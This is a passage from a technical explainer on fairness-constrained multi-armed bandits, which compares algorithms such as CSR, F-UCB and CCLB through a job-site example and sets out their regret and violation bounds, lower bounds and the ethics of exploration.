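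At a tolerance of 0.05, the job site cannot use A, its best arm and the usual benchmark for regret. Running B, the best fair arm, for every user would lose 0.155 per round against A, or 1,550 successful searches over 10,000 users. Any rule that uses only B and C loses at least that much in every round, so its regret against A grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This loss comes from the fairness constraint, so learning more about the arms cannot reduce it below 0.155 per round.

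Regret measured against the best fair arm counts only the loss from not knowing which arm that is. A site that always runs B then has no regret, and one that always runs C has a regret of 0.12 per round.

The drawback is that breaking the constraint can make regret negative, as in the simulations described earlier. Regret is −0.155 per round for a site that runs A, so it means little unless the violation is reported with it. In some of their results, Huh and colleagues add the two and call the sum the joint loss. But A exceeds the tolerance by 0.20, so its joint loss is only 0.045 per round, compared with 0.12 for C. By that measure, a site that always breaks the constraint does better than one that obeys it with a mediocre arm. It seems safer to report regret and violation separately, and the guarantees Huh and colleagues prove for their algorithms limit each one.

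The benchmark also depends on whether the site may mix arms. If only the average gap counts, the best permitted policy runs A in one round in 21 and earns about 0.627 per round. A site that always runs B then earns about 0.007 less per round.

Simple regret would be the natural measure when only the final choice matters, but Gao and Feng regard it as undefined for unfair arms. They instead use the probability that the final choice is any arm other than the best fair one. Choosing C, which is fair but mediocre, therefore counts as the same error as choosing A.

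### Learning about one arm from another

Gao and Feng's method, constrained successive rejection (CSR), extends an algorithm by Sen and colleagues that ignores fairness. It relies on the fact that data from one arm carry information about the others. Arms i and j differ only in how they set the variable V, such as an ad's score, from its parents pa(V), so

$$\mathbb{E}_i[Y] = \mathbb{E}_j\!\left[Y \cdot \frac{P_i(V \mid pa(V))}{P_j(V \mid pa(V))}\right].$$

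In the earlier example of two ads that earn 2 cents and 1 cent, suppose the platform has only run the algorithm that puts each ad on top half the time. A candidate algorithm would put the better-paying ad on top 80% of the time. Each record of that ad gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each record of the other gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.8 cents, which is the candidate's true expected reward, even though the platform has never run it.

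To estimate the gap, Gao and Feng multiply by a further ratio for the variables that sex directly influences. Suppose 60% of women and 30% of men search for part-time work, and an algorithm succeeds for half of those searches and 80% of the rest. Women's success rate is then 0.62. To find what it would be if they searched as men do, the site gives women's part-time searches a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and their other searches a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The reweighted average is 0.71, so the gap is 0.09.

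The site needs to know how sex affects searches and how each algorithm sets V, but not how V leads to a job. It must also know the distributions of all the variables through which sex affects the reward. If employers treated men and women differently after an application, these weights would not account for it.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when two arms behave very differently. If the running algorithm showed the better-paying ad in only 1% of views, each of those records would get a weight of 80, and a handful of them would determine the estimate. CSR therefore discards records whose weights exceed a limit, which is called clipping. This makes the estimate steadier but biases it. In phase l, the limit is proportional to l and the bias is at most 1/2^l. Early estimates are therefore stable but crude, while later ones use more data and so can include larger weights without becoming unstable.

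### Dropping unfair and inferior arms together

CSR divides its budget into phases. Each one has four steps:

1. Divide the phase's rounds among the arms so that the least certain estimate for any remaining arm is as accurate as possible. The platform can also pay to recruit volunteers of a particular sex if it lacks data on one group.
2. Estimate every remaining arm's reward and its gap in both directions.
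3. Confirm an arm as fair if its estimated gaps are within the tolerance with at least 3/2^l to spare. If the method cannot confirm any arm, go to the next phase.
4. Drop every arm with a gap that exceeds the tolerance by more than 3/2^l. Also drop every arm whose estimated reward is more than 5/2^l below that of the best arm confirmed as fair.

The last step compares only confirmed arms. If it compared every arm, A could eliminate B, the best fair arm, on reward before the site discovered that A was unfair.

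If the estimates were exact, the search among A, B and C at a tolerance of 0.05 would go as follows:

| Phase | Margin for gaps | Margin for rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.313 | A's gap is clearly too large, but no arm is confirmed as fair, so A stays |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.078 | CSR confirms C and drops A |
| 9 | 0.006 | 0.010 | CSR confirms B, drops C and names B |

The unfair arm is easy to recognise, and most of the work goes into establishing that B's gap, which is 0.04, is below the 0.05 threshold.

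If the method has not confirmed any arm by the end, it returns the answer that no fair arm exists. A site whose budget ran out before phase 6 would get this answer even though B and C are both fair.

### What the error bounds promise

Gao and Feng prove that the probability of error falls exponentially with the budget, apart from a slowly growing factor. With K arms, T rounds and n(T) phases, it is at most

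$$8K^2\rho^* \exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{8\,\bar{H}\,L(T)}\right), \qquad L(T) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n(T)}.$$

The number of phases grows only with the logarithm of T. H̄ measures the difficulty of the problem:

$$\bar{H} = \max_{k \neq k^*} \frac{\rho_k^3 \, 4^{\rho_k}}{v_k^2}.$$

Here k* is the best fair arm, ρ_k is the phase in which arm k should drop out, ρ* is an upper limit on those phases, and v_k is larger when data from one arm are more informative about the others. The main text has the square of ρ_k instead of its cube, but the proof gives the cube. An arm that is inferior or unfair by a margin of Δ drops out after roughly log₂(10/Δ) phases, so halving the smallest margin multiplies the number of rounds needed by about four. On the job site, the smallest margin is the 0.01 by which B meets the tolerance. The search would have been much shorter if the tolerance had been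 0.10.

If no arm is fair, the probability that CSR says so is at least

$$1 - 4K\,n(T)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\xi^2\, T\, v^2}{32\, n(T)^3 L(T)}\right),$$

where ξ is the smallest distance between any arm's gap and the tolerance, and v is the lowest value of the information measure. This is the guarantee mentioned earlier, and it can take a long time to become useful. With only A and B available and a tolerance of 0.03, ξ is 0.01. After 10,000 rounds the bound is still below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The algorithm may do far better in practice than such a bound suggests, which is why the tests matter.

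### Tests against a two-stage search

Gao and Feng's baseline uses half its budget to identify the fair arms, then the other half to run Sen and colleagues' algorithm on the arms that remain. CSR and the baseline each have two versions. V1 estimates rewards and gaps from the current phase's data only, and V2 uses all the data collected so far.

The simulations had 30 arms, one of which stood for an algorithm already in use. The methods could sample that arm freely but could take only about √T samples from all the others together. With 10,000 rounds, this is 100 samples for 29 arms, so the methods relied almost entirely on reweighting.

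| Setting | Fair arms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No effective constraint | 30 of 30 | V2 of both methods soon made no errors |
| Loose tolerance | 22 of 30 | CSR V2 had the lowest error, and CSR V1 was similar to the two-stage V1 |
| Tight tolerance (0.03) | 9 of 30 | All had high error, but CSR V2 was clearly best and kept improving |

Dropping unfair and inferior arms together doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since CSR V1 did about as well as its two-stage counterpart in both constrained settings. The clear gains came from also reusing earlier data.

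In further simulations, with margins of about 0.02, Gao and Feng varied how much the arms differed from the one in use. When the differences were large for both rewards and gaps, even CSR V2 returned the wrong arm about 85% of the time at the largest budget. Reducing either difference lowered this error rate to about 75%. A platform that wants to try something very unlike its current algorithm will therefore probably get little help from its old records.

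The last test used HEPAR-II, the 70-variable liver-disease model mentioned earlier. Gao and Feng generated ten random rules for how fibrosis depends on its causes and treated them as the arms, with carcinoma as the reward. Nobody could choose such an arm, so the network serves only as a complicated causal graph. The budget ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 runs at each size. Both versions of CSR had lower error than both versions of the baseline, while observing only six of the 70 variables. The two-stage V2 did poorly, and Gao and Feng suspect that its first stage often discarded the best fair arm.

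These results support CSR over a simple baseline, but they also show that the problem is hard when the tolerance is tight. The method handles one sensitive attribute with two values and assumes the relevant parts of the causal graph are known.

CSR also makes only the final choice fair. While it searches, it may run A on many users, including women who would have done as well under an arm with a much smaller gap.

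### Keeping every decision fair

Huang and colleagues want no customer to receive an unfair recommendation, even during learning. Their algorithm, F-UCB, adds a fairness check to D-UCB, the causal version of UCB discussed earlier, which made many unfair recommendations.

Both algorithms need less data because they use a separating set, a group of variables whose values capture everything the customer's and the item's features can reveal about the reward. In the email-advertising task, these variables are the send time, the email template and how well the email fits the user. They have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations, while the three user features and three email features have 288, so the algorithm needs to learn 12 average rewards instead of 288. D-UCB's regret grows roughly as √(|W|T), where |W| is the number of combinations, so the drop from 288 to 12 reduces the bound by a factor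 of almost five.

For each arriving customer, F-UCB proceeds as follows:

1. It averages the rewards seen so far for each combination w of the separating variables.
2. It weights these averages by how likely each policy is to produce each combination, and adds a margin of error. This gives an upper limit on the policy's expected reward.
3. It repeats the calculation with the customer's sex set to each value, and takes the difference as the estimated gap.
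4. It adds a margin to the gap as well, and keeps only policies for which this upper limit is at most τ.
5. Among those, it uses the policy with the highest upper limit on reward.

The margin for the gap is the average of √(8 log(1/δ)/N_w) over the combinations, where N_w is the number of times combination w has occurred (or 1 if it has not occurred yet) and δ is the accepted chance of error.

The algorithm is thus optimistic about reward and pessimistic about fairness. F-UCB excludes a policy until the data show that it is fair, so with little data it would reject B. CSR instead keeps an arm until the data show that it is unfair.

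### When the data cannot identify the gap

F-UCB can estimate the gap from ordinary records if sex does not influence the customer's other recorded features. If it does, changing the customer's sex might also have changed those features, and the records do not show what they would have been. Huang and colleagues then calculate the lowest and highest rewards that the unknown features could produce. If b stands for the features that sex influences, z for the variables in the separating set that are neither customer nor item features, and s* for the hypothetical sex, the expected reward μ from item a satisfies

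$$\sum_z \min_b \mathbb{E}[R \mid s^*, w]\,P(z \mid x, a) \;\le\; \mu_{a,s^*} \;\le\; \sum_z \max_b \mathbb{E}[R \mid s^*, w]\,P(z \mid x, a),$$

where w combines z with the relevant customer and item features, including b.

Suppose the site is considering algorithm F from the earlier example for a woman with a career break. Her expected reward is 0.58. If she were a man, it would be 0.60 with a career break and 0.90 without one. The site doesn't know whether she would have had a career break as a man, so it can only place the gap between 0.02 and 0.32. At a tolerance of 0.05, it cannot show that F is fair to her. It can show that algorithm G is fair to her, because G gives everyone an expected reward of 0.70 regardless of sex or work history.

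This range reflects uncertainty about how sex would have affected this person's career, which more records of the same kind would not reduce. The site must either get better causal knowledge or accept that it will sometimes reject a fair arm.

### The regret bound and its benchmark

Let Δ₀ be the largest gap, over all rounds, of some policy that is always fair (a "safe policy"). The regret bound for F-UCB has the form

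$$R_T \le \left(\frac{2}{\tau - \Delta_0} + 1\right) \times \text{a term that grows roughly as } \sqrt{|W|\,T}.$$

The first factor depends on how far the safe policy's gap is below the tolerance. On the job site, this factor is 41 if the safe policy is C, whose gap is zero, and 201 if it is B. If the safe policy's gap equalled the tolerance, the bound would be infinite.

In the main text, Huang and colleagues define regret against the best policy in the whole policy space, as they do for D-UCB. The bound cannot hold for that benchmark in general, because a site that must avoid A loses at least 0.155 per round against it. The site's regret therefore grows at least in proportion to T and eventually exceeds any multiple of √T. The proof in the appendix instead supports a bound on regret against the best fair policy. It writes the optimal policy as a mixture of the safe policy and the best policy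 in the fair set, and one step works only if that mixture's gap is within the tolerance.

This matches the paper on which the proof is based, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020). *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* studies a learner that sees a reward and a cost in each round and must keep the expected cost below a threshold. It defines regret against the best policy that meets the threshold. The learner starts with one action known to be safe and mixes it with riskier ones. Suppose the site knows that C's gap is zero and B's is at most 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.05, it can run B for a random half of its users and C for the rest, because the average gap is then at most 0.05. B's share can rise as evidence about B accumulates.

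F-UCB's proof also uses such a mixture, but the algorithm Huang and colleagues describe chooses a single item for each kind of customer, without randomising. If running C provides no information about B, a site that isn't allowed to mix them will never collect the evidence it needs to approve B, and will run C forever, losing 0.12 per round. F-UCB avoids this only when the policies already approved produce the same combinations of separating variables as those not yet approved.

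A narrow safety margin can make the problem harder whatever the algorithm. Pacchiano and colleagues show that in the worst case no algorithm in their setting can achieve regret below the order of 1/(τ − c)², where c is the safe action's cost. Ignoring constants, this bound is 400 for a margin of 0.05 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01. Their learner also observes a cost after every action, whereas the job site has to infer the gap from rewards.

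### F-UCB's results

Huang and colleagues ran F-UCB on the email-advertising task for 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over five trials.

| Tolerance | F-UCB's regret | Unfair decisions by F-UCB | Unfair decisions by UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 392 | 0 | 3,030 |
| 0.2 | 364 | 0 | 1,383 |
| 0.3 | 355 | 0 | 482 |
| 0.4 | 318 | 0 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 314 | 0 | 18 |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.1 raised F-UCB's regret by about a quarter, or 0.016 per round. This increase is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark, though it suggests that fairness sacrificed little reward in this task. The researchers plot F-UCB's regret on the same graph as the regret of algorithms that ignore fairness, so they probably compared all of them with the unconstrained optimum. If so, the regret includes reward lost to the fairness constraint as well as reward lost while learning.

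In the test that combined public data on people and videos, F-UCB again made no unfair decisions. Its regret was 361 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 296 at 0.5, compared with about 250 for Fair-LinUCB, the earlier algorithm that left many individuals with large gaps. Huang and colleagues attribute Fair-LinUCB's lower regret to the simulated reward, which was a linear function of the features and so suited that algorithm.

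### Where the first safe policy comes from

As Chen and colleagues point out, it is not clear how F-UCB could have made no unfair decisions from the start. In the email task it began with no observations, so it had no evidence that any policy was fair. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the learner is given a safe action, and they consider this essential. Huang and colleagues assume only that a safe policy exists, and F-UCB does not use that policy when it estimates rewards or decides which policies are fair. Chen and colleagues therefore see no guarantee that F-UCB has any approved policies in the early rounds.

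The published formula suggests that the problem can last much longer than that. In the experiments, the accepted chance of error in round t was 1/t², so the margin for a combination seen N times is √(16 log t / N). Even if every previous round had produced the same combination, the margin in round 5,000 would still be about 0.165. At a tolerance of 0.1, F-UCB could not have approved any policy after the first round. The version Huang and colleagues tested presumably used narrower margins or had a safe policy to fall back on. Chen and colleagues could not compare F-UCB with their method because its code was not available.

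How serious this is depends on the application. A job site that has run C for years and measured its gap carefully can start from that safe policy. It doesn't need a precise figure for the gap, because Pacchiano and colleagues show that a learner who knows only that an action is safe can play it for a while to estimate the margin. A new site has no such record. Chen and colleagues point out that a safe decision is hard to identify before collecting any data, because its fairness depends on the same unknown quantities as its reward. They instead allow some violations during learning and limit the total.

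## Learning with some violations allowed, and how fast anyone can learn

In most bandit problems with constraints, including the one in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025), the learner observes a cost as well as a reward after every action. A job site that wants to limit its counterfactual gap observes only whether each user finds a job, not whether a woman would have found one had she been a man. It therefore cannot measure how unfair an arm is by trying it a few times.

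F-UCB uses only policies it can already show to be fair, so it needs a safe policy to start from. Chen et al. and Huh et al. drop that requirement and allow the learner to make unfair decisions. They aim for both the regret and the total violation to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

### One set of weights for both rewards

The 2025 algorithm of Chen and colleagues is called CCLB, for "constrained causal logistic bandits". Let z describe a person and a decision, and let f(z) be a list of n numbers that encodes this description. The learner knows f but not the list of weights θ. The expected reward is g(f(z)·θ), where g(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) turns a score into a probability. If z′ is the same description with only the sensitive attribute changed, the counterfactual gap is

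$$\Delta = g(f(z)\cdot\theta) - g(f(z')\cdot\theta).$$

Both terms use the same weights, so a learner that estimates them from actual rewards can predict counterfactual rewards it has never observed. Suppose being a man adds 1 to the log-odds of success under every arm, and the site has estimated this from its existing arms. It then tries a new arm on women only, and half of them succeed. The model predicts that 73% of otherwise identical men would succeed, which gives a gap of 0.23.

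In each round, CCLB finds all the weights that fit the past rewards almost as well as the best-fitting ones, and uses those that predict the highest reward. This is the same optimism as in UCB. CCLB estimates each decision's gap with the same weights and adds no safety margin.

### A penalty that rises after violations

CCLB does not screen out decisions that look unfair. It picks the one with the highest value of

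$$\text{estimated reward} - \phi_t\,(|\hat\Delta| - \tau),$$

where the penalty φ starts at zero. After each round, the penalty changes by (ρ/√T) × (|Δ̂| − τ), so it rises after an unfair decision and falls after a fair one. It always stays between zero and a cap, ρ.

Suppose the job site has 10,000 users, a tolerance of 0.10, a cap of 20 and arms A, B and C. For simplicity, assume its estimates are exact. The site starts with A, whose gap of 0.25 exceeds the tolerance by 0.15, so the penalty rises by 0.03 per round. After 25 rounds the penalty reaches 0.75, and B scores higher than A. B's gap is 0.06 below the tolerance, so each round with B lowers the penalty by 0.012, and the site soon switches back to A. From then on the penalty stays close to 0.74, and the site uses A in about two rounds out of seven.

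This is the shadow price from the earlier example with the same tolerance, and the mixture is the best one whose average gap is 0.10. CCLB finds both without knowing the price in advance. But it keeps running A, which is unfair every time. After 10,000 rounds, the violation is about 4 if the rounds with B offset the rounds with A. Otherwise it is about 430 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

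Chen and colleagues prove a limit only on the total in which fair rounds offset unfair ones. Huh and colleagues criticise this and count every excess separately in their own results. The appropriate total depends on the kind of harm, as it did with the weekly schedule for running A and B.

### How tightening trades regret for violation

Let S be a limit on the size of the weights. Apart from logarithms and smaller terms, Chen and colleagues bound regret by ρnS√T and violation by nS√T. One of the smaller terms hardly grows with T but is large when success is very rare or almost certain. Chen and colleagues measure regret against the best mixture that meets the tolerance on average, which is a harder benchmark than the best fair arm (0.664 against 0.62 in this example).

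The proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires some mixture of decisions to have an average gap at least δ below the tolerance in every round. The learner doesn't need this mixture as an input, but the cap ρ must be at least 2/δ. In the example, C has no gap, so δ is 0.10 and a cap of 20 is enough. If the site had only A and B and a tolerance of 0.05, δ would be 0.01 and the cap would have to be 200, which would make the regret bound ten times as large.

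Chen and colleagues write the tightness parameter described earlier as ε. Tightening the limit by ε subtracts εT from the violation bound. Since the original bound grows roughly as √T, an ε of order 1/√T is enough to bring it to zero, provided ε stays below δ.

The regret bound rises only slightly, but regret is now measured against the best policy under the stricter limit. Compared with the original benchmark, the learner may lose a further εT/δ. On the job site, the loss calculated earlier for a tightening of 0.02 adds up to about 150 successful searches over 10,000 users and grows in proportion to T. To keep regret growing slowly, the learner therefore has to use a smaller ε in longer runs.

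A violation bound of zero also does not mean that every decision is fair. With ε at 0.02, the site uses A in 19% of rounds instead of 29%. The total violation falls to about −200 when rounds under the limit offset rounds over it, but the excesses alone still add up to almost 290. The site stops using A only if it tightens the limit by 0.06, down to B's gap.

### Why regret and violation must be read together

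Chen and colleagues also report penalised regret, which counts the reward from every unfair decision as zero. The learner can still see and learn from the actual reward. The table shows what the three measures would be if the job site used one arm for 10,000 rounds at a tolerance of 0.05. The benchmark is B, the best fair arm.

| Arm | Regret | Violation | Penalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1,550 | 2,000 | 6,200 |
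| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| D | −300 | 5,500 | 6,200 |

Regret alone ranks A first and D above B. B and C tie on violation alone. Penalised regret ranks B first, but it gives A and D the same score even though D's violation is almost three times as large. This is because the penalty depends on how many decisions are unfair, not on how unfair they are.

This difference may explain a puzzling result in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. In each round, the learner chose among 20 decisions, at least 12 of which were fair at a tolerance of 0.2. Plain CCLB had much lower penalised regret than two algorithms that ignored fairness. A tightened version with ε = 0.14 had higher regret than plain CCLB, as the theory predicts, but also slightly more violation. In long runs, its penalised regret was nevertheless lower than plain CCLB's, and it barely changed between 6,000 and 10,000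 rounds.

These results are compatible if the tightened version made fewer unfair decisions but exceeded the tolerance by more each time. For example, a learner that exceeds the tolerance 100 times by 0.15 has a total violation of 15, while one that exceeds it 1,000 times by 0.01 has a total of 10, despite making ten times as many unfair decisions.

In further tests at a tolerance of 0.16, tightening the limit increased regret and reduced violation, as expected. The exception was a tightness of 0.16, which left a limit of zero. No decision could meet that limit, and violation was high. The main simulation may have had a milder version of this problem, because its tightened limit was 0.06 and the researchers guaranteed 12 fair decisions only at 0.2.

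Chen and colleagues also varied the tolerance for plain CCLB. Violation was close to zero at a tolerance of 0.86, where almost every decision counts as fair, but it was also fairly low at 0.06. They explain that almost every decision exceeds the limit when it is this strict, so the penalty rises and the learner becomes cautious.

### Two situations that produce the same data

CCLB can predict counterfactual rewards only if actual rewards reveal the weights that matter. Huh and colleagues prove that without some such condition, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation low. Their proof uses the two situations with identical rewards described earlier. The second action is always fair. The first earns 1/4 more, but in one of the situations it exceeds the tolerance of 1/8 by 1/2. Each choice has the following consequences per round:

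| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| First action is fair | No regret or violation | Regret of 1/4 |
| First action is unfair | Regret of −1/4, violation of 1/2 | No regret or violation |

Since the learner cannot tell the situations apart, it uses the first action equally often in each, on average. If it uses that action in less than a third of the T rounds, its regret when the action is fair is at least T/6. If it uses the action in a third or more, its violation when the action is unfair is at least T/6. Over 10,000 rounds, either the regret or the violation is therefore at least 1,667. No algorithm can avoid this, and a longer run does not help because the bound grows in proportion to T.

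In the example, the first action's features are actually (1/2, 0) and become (1/2, 1/2) after the change in the attribute. The second weight therefore affects only the counterfactual reward, which is 3/4 if the weight is 0 and 1/8 if it is −2 log 21. Similarly, if all the job site's users were women, it could learn exactly how well each arm serves them without learning anything about how they would have done as men.

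Huh and colleagues object that the 2025 paper's assumptions do not rule this out. The proof for CCLB treats errors in counterfactual predictions as shrinking at the same rate as errors in actual ones, because both sets of features lie in the same space. In the example, the counterfactual errors never shrink.

The bound also fails if fair rounds can offset unfair ones. When the first action is unfair, the learner can use it in at most about a fifth of the rounds if the total violation, after offsetting, is not to grow in proportion to T. When the action is fair, using it that rarely loses at least about T/5 in reward. The example meets all of Chen and colleagues' stated conditions, including Slater's, so their two √T bounds cannot hold in general without a further assumption.

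Huh and colleagues therefore add a coverage condition. It requires that, if the learner chose arms at random, the actual features it saw would vary enough to reveal every weight. No single arm has to reveal them all. The site might learn the effect of sex from one arm and the effect of a career break from another. The site would fail the condition if all its users were women and one of the weights were for being a man.

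### Separate limits on three effects

The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues makes a stronger coverage assumption. According to Huh and colleagues, it requires each action on its own to reveal every weight. The algorithm also uses forced exploration, so it doesn't depend on favourable decisions for the data it needs.

Its main addition is separate limits on the direct, indirect and spurious effects of the sensitive attribute, whereas CCLB limits only the direct effect. For the job site's algorithm F, the direct effect of sex was 0.02 and the effect through work history was 0.09. A site that tolerates some influence through work history could set limits of 0.05 and 0.10, and F would pass. With only the direct limit, F would pass however large its indirect effect was. Separate limits also exclude algorithms whose large effects cancel each other out.

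The learner may exceed the limits at first, but the paper proves that regret and violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, both for logistic rewards and for a version that assumes no particular formula. The proof does not need Slater's condition, which would require some arm to be comfortably within the limits. Such results are hard to get even when the learner observes costs. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) describes earlier work in which regret and violation grew as T^(3/4) without the condition. Ignoring constants, this is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for the square-root rate.

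For logistic rewards, the 2026 algorithm takes the same amount of computation in every round, while CCLB takes longer as its records grow. *Towards Fair Sequential Decision-Making*, another version of the same paper, reports a nearly optimal regret bound for this case, whose leading term is similar to the one for problems without constraints.

### Why the loss can grow as T to the power 2/3

Under the weaker coverage condition of Huh and colleagues, the learner can always find out which arms are fair but may have to use bad arms to do so. They show this with three arms: a high-reward arm H that may be unfair, a safe arm S that is slightly worse, and an informative arm E that is much worse. The table gives one version of the example, with a tolerance of 0.031.

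| Action | Expected reward | Gap if H is fair | Gap if H is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.500 | 0 | 0.062 |
| S | 0.493 | 0 | 0 |
| E | About 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The learner can't tell whether H is fair from the rewards of H and S, which are the same either way. E's rewards differ because the weight that determines H's counterfactual reward also affects E's actual reward. If H is fair, E succeeds for 27% of all users. If H is unfair, E succeeds for 31% of one kind of user and 24% of another, and the two kinds are equally common.

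A difference of a few percentage points takes many observations to detect. The learner must use E roughly 300 times to get even moderately good evidence, and each use lowers the chance of success by about 0.23, so it gives up around 70 successes. If the learner doesn't explore, it must either use S, which loses 0.007 per round if H is fair, or use H, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.031 per round if H is unfair.

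The general rate comes from balancing these two kinds of loss. Let α be the size of the hidden difference. Ignoring constants:

1. Detecting the difference takes about 1/α² uses of E, each of which has a fixed cost.
2. Remaining ignorant costs about α per round, or αT in total.
3. If α is large, detection is cheap. If α is small, ignorance is cheap. The worst case is in between, where 1/α² = αT.
4. This gives α = T^(−1/3) and a loss of about T^(2/3).

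With a million rounds, the worst α is 0.01. Detecting unfairness then takes about 10,000 uses of E, and failing to detect it also leads to a loss of about 10,000. The square-root rate would give only 1,000. A learner can achieve that faster rate in an ordinary bandit problem because each use of an arm that looks good gives evidence about its reward. Here, the learner can use H a million times without finding out whether it is fair.

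Huh and colleagues extend the argument to K actions and d features, with many high-reward actions of which only one is fair. The sum of regret and violation must then grow at least as fast as

$$\big(V_\star \min\{\log K,\, d\}\big)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3},$$

where V⋆ measures how uncertain the hardest relevant estimate remains after random exploration. If V⋆ is eight times as large, the unavoidable loss doubles.

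This is consistent with the faster rate reported for the 2026 algorithm of Chen and colleagues, because that algorithm relies on a stronger assumption, which rules out actions like H whose rewards give no information about the weights. The disagreement is over which assumption is more realistic. A learner that uses one arm for everybody can easily end up in the situation of the three-action example, particularly if the arm's success barely depends on the features that matter for fairness.

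Learning can be slow for reasons other than hidden rewards. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a rule that people with similar features must have similar chances of getting each of two actions. The learner knows in advance exactly what the rule requires, so it can comply in every round. Yet with d features, regret grows roughly as T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when d is at least four, and for one common way of measuring similarity no algorithm can do better. With four features this rate is again T^(2/3), and with ten it is T^(8/9).

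This is because a lender under this rule cannot switch abruptly from rejecting to approving applicants at the boundary where approval becomes worthwhile. It has to raise the probability of approval gradually, and the best way to do this depends on how many applicants there are on each side of every part of that boundary. So the lender has more to learn than it would without the rule, even though it already knows which policies are fair.

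### Exploring first and then exploiting

Huh and colleagues give two algorithms that match their lower limit apart from logarithms and a term that hardly grows with T. The simpler one works as follows:

1. Choose actions at random for the first m rounds, and use the results to estimate the weights.
2. For each later user, calculate a range of plausible rewards and a range of plausible gaps for every action.
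3. Keep every action whose range of gaps includes at least one value within the tolerance.
4. Among these, use the action with the highest plausible reward.

Like CSR and unlike F-UCB, this method drops an action only if the data show that it is unfair. If the ranges are correct, the best fair action always remains available. The method may use an unfair action, but only if the range containing the true gap also contains a fair value, so the violation cannot exceed the range's width.

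Exploring for longer makes the ranges narrower but exposes more users to random actions. Huh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, neither regret nor violation exceeds

$$m + 1024\,T\sqrt{\frac{V_\star\,\ell}{m}},$$

where ℓ is a factor that grows with the confidence required. The first term is the most that exploration can cost, and the second is the loss from imprecise estimates afterwards. Making the two about equal gives an m that grows as T^(2/3), and so does the total.

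The constant 1,024 makes this guarantee useless for moderate runs. Even if V⋆ × ℓ were only 1, a learner that followed the formula with 10,000 users would explore for all of them. It would stop exploring early only if it had more than a million users. The theorem establishes how losses grow in the long run, but the job site would have to find a sensible value of m another way.

The second algorithm doesn't need to know V⋆. Suppose it has used 400 of its 10,000 rounds to collect data. When a new user arrives, it exploits only if its widest range for that user is at most 400/10,000 = 0.04. Even if every round had ranges that wide, the total regret or violation would be at most 400, which is no more than exploration may already have caused. If the range is wider, the algorithm explores until it has 800 observations and then recalculates its estimates. It schedules these exploration rounds before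 seeing who arrives, since choosing users with unusually wide ranges would bias the data.

### Testing the methods

Huh and colleagues compared their methods with CCLB, the 2026 algorithm of Chen and colleagues and an algorithm that ignores fairness. Each test had 10,000 rounds and ten repetitions.

One test had five actions, ten features and a tolerance of 0.05. The researchers made one feature hard to learn about from actual rewards but clearly visible in the counterfactual features. Its true weight was zero, so it did not affect which actions were fair, but the learners were not given this information. The other test, adapted from the simulation in the 2025 paper, had 20 actions and a tolerance of 0.001.

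In both tests, the explore-then-exploit methods had less violation and lower penalised regret than the other three algorithms. Some of those three had negative regret, so ranking by regret alone would put them above a method that knew the best fair action from the start, which has zero regret by definition.

The researchers then made the difficult feature progressively harder to learn about, which raised V⋆ from 2.6 to 21.5. The rewards and the fair actions stayed the same, but the simpler method's violation and penalised regret rose with V⋆, as the theory predicts. The adaptive method also did worse when V⋆ was highest.

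These tests support the theory but are weaker evidence that the new methods are better in practice. The simpler method chose its exploration length using the true weights and the features of future users, which no real learner would have. Both methods also used much narrower ranges than the proofs require.

The comparison may have been unfair to CCLB as well. Its theory requires a penalty cap of at least 2/δ, and δ can't be larger than the tolerance, so the cap should have been at least 40 in the first test and 2,000 in the second. Huh and colleagues set it at 10. With that cap and a tolerance of 0.001, an action with a gap of 0.011 would lose at most 0.1 from its score, so CCLB might keep choosing it. The researchers also changed the 2026 algorithm, replacing its separate limits with a single limit on the gap.

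### Who bears the cost of exploration

The three-action example raises an ethical problem as well as a statistical one. To find out whether H is fair, the site has to give some users E, which it knows is much worse for them. Later users benefit from what the site learns, but the users who got E benefit only if they come back.

*Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) points out that standard algorithms spread the losses from exploration over all rounds when they calculate regret. This can hide unfair expected losses for people who arrive early, such as the first participants in a clinical trial. Other researchers have responded by replacing the ordinary average over rounds with a generalised mean, which can give more weight to the rounds where people do worst.

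The burden can also fall on the group that the constraint is meant to protect. Suppose the job site explores by choosing among A, B, C and D at random. Women's average success rate is then 0.525, compared with 0.60 under B, while men's is almost 0.75, compared with 0.64. The gap between them is more than four times the tolerance of 0.05. If about 460 users take part, half of them women, around 17 fewer women find a job than would have under B.

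Some exploration is probably justified, because a site that never explores may treat women unfairly for years without its operators knowing. But the case for exploring depends on the size of the site. In the three-action example, using S for 10,000 users would give up at most about 70 successes, roughly the number lost by exploring. S is fair to everybody and spreads the loss evenly, so a small site has little reason to use E. With a million users, S could give up almost 7,000 successes, so the case for exploring is much stronger.

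The operator can also share the burden more fairly by spreading the 460 exploratory rounds at random over all 10,000 users. Everyone would then have the same chance, about 5%, of being given an exploratory round, and early users would not bear all the losses. The total loss would still grow roughly as T^(2/3), although the part that comes from imprecise estimates would be about twice as large. Another option is to pay volunteers, as Gao and Feng suggest for groups on which a platform lacks data. Volunteers would still get worse results for a time, but they would have agreed to this and been paid for it.

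## Decisions that change people's later circumstances

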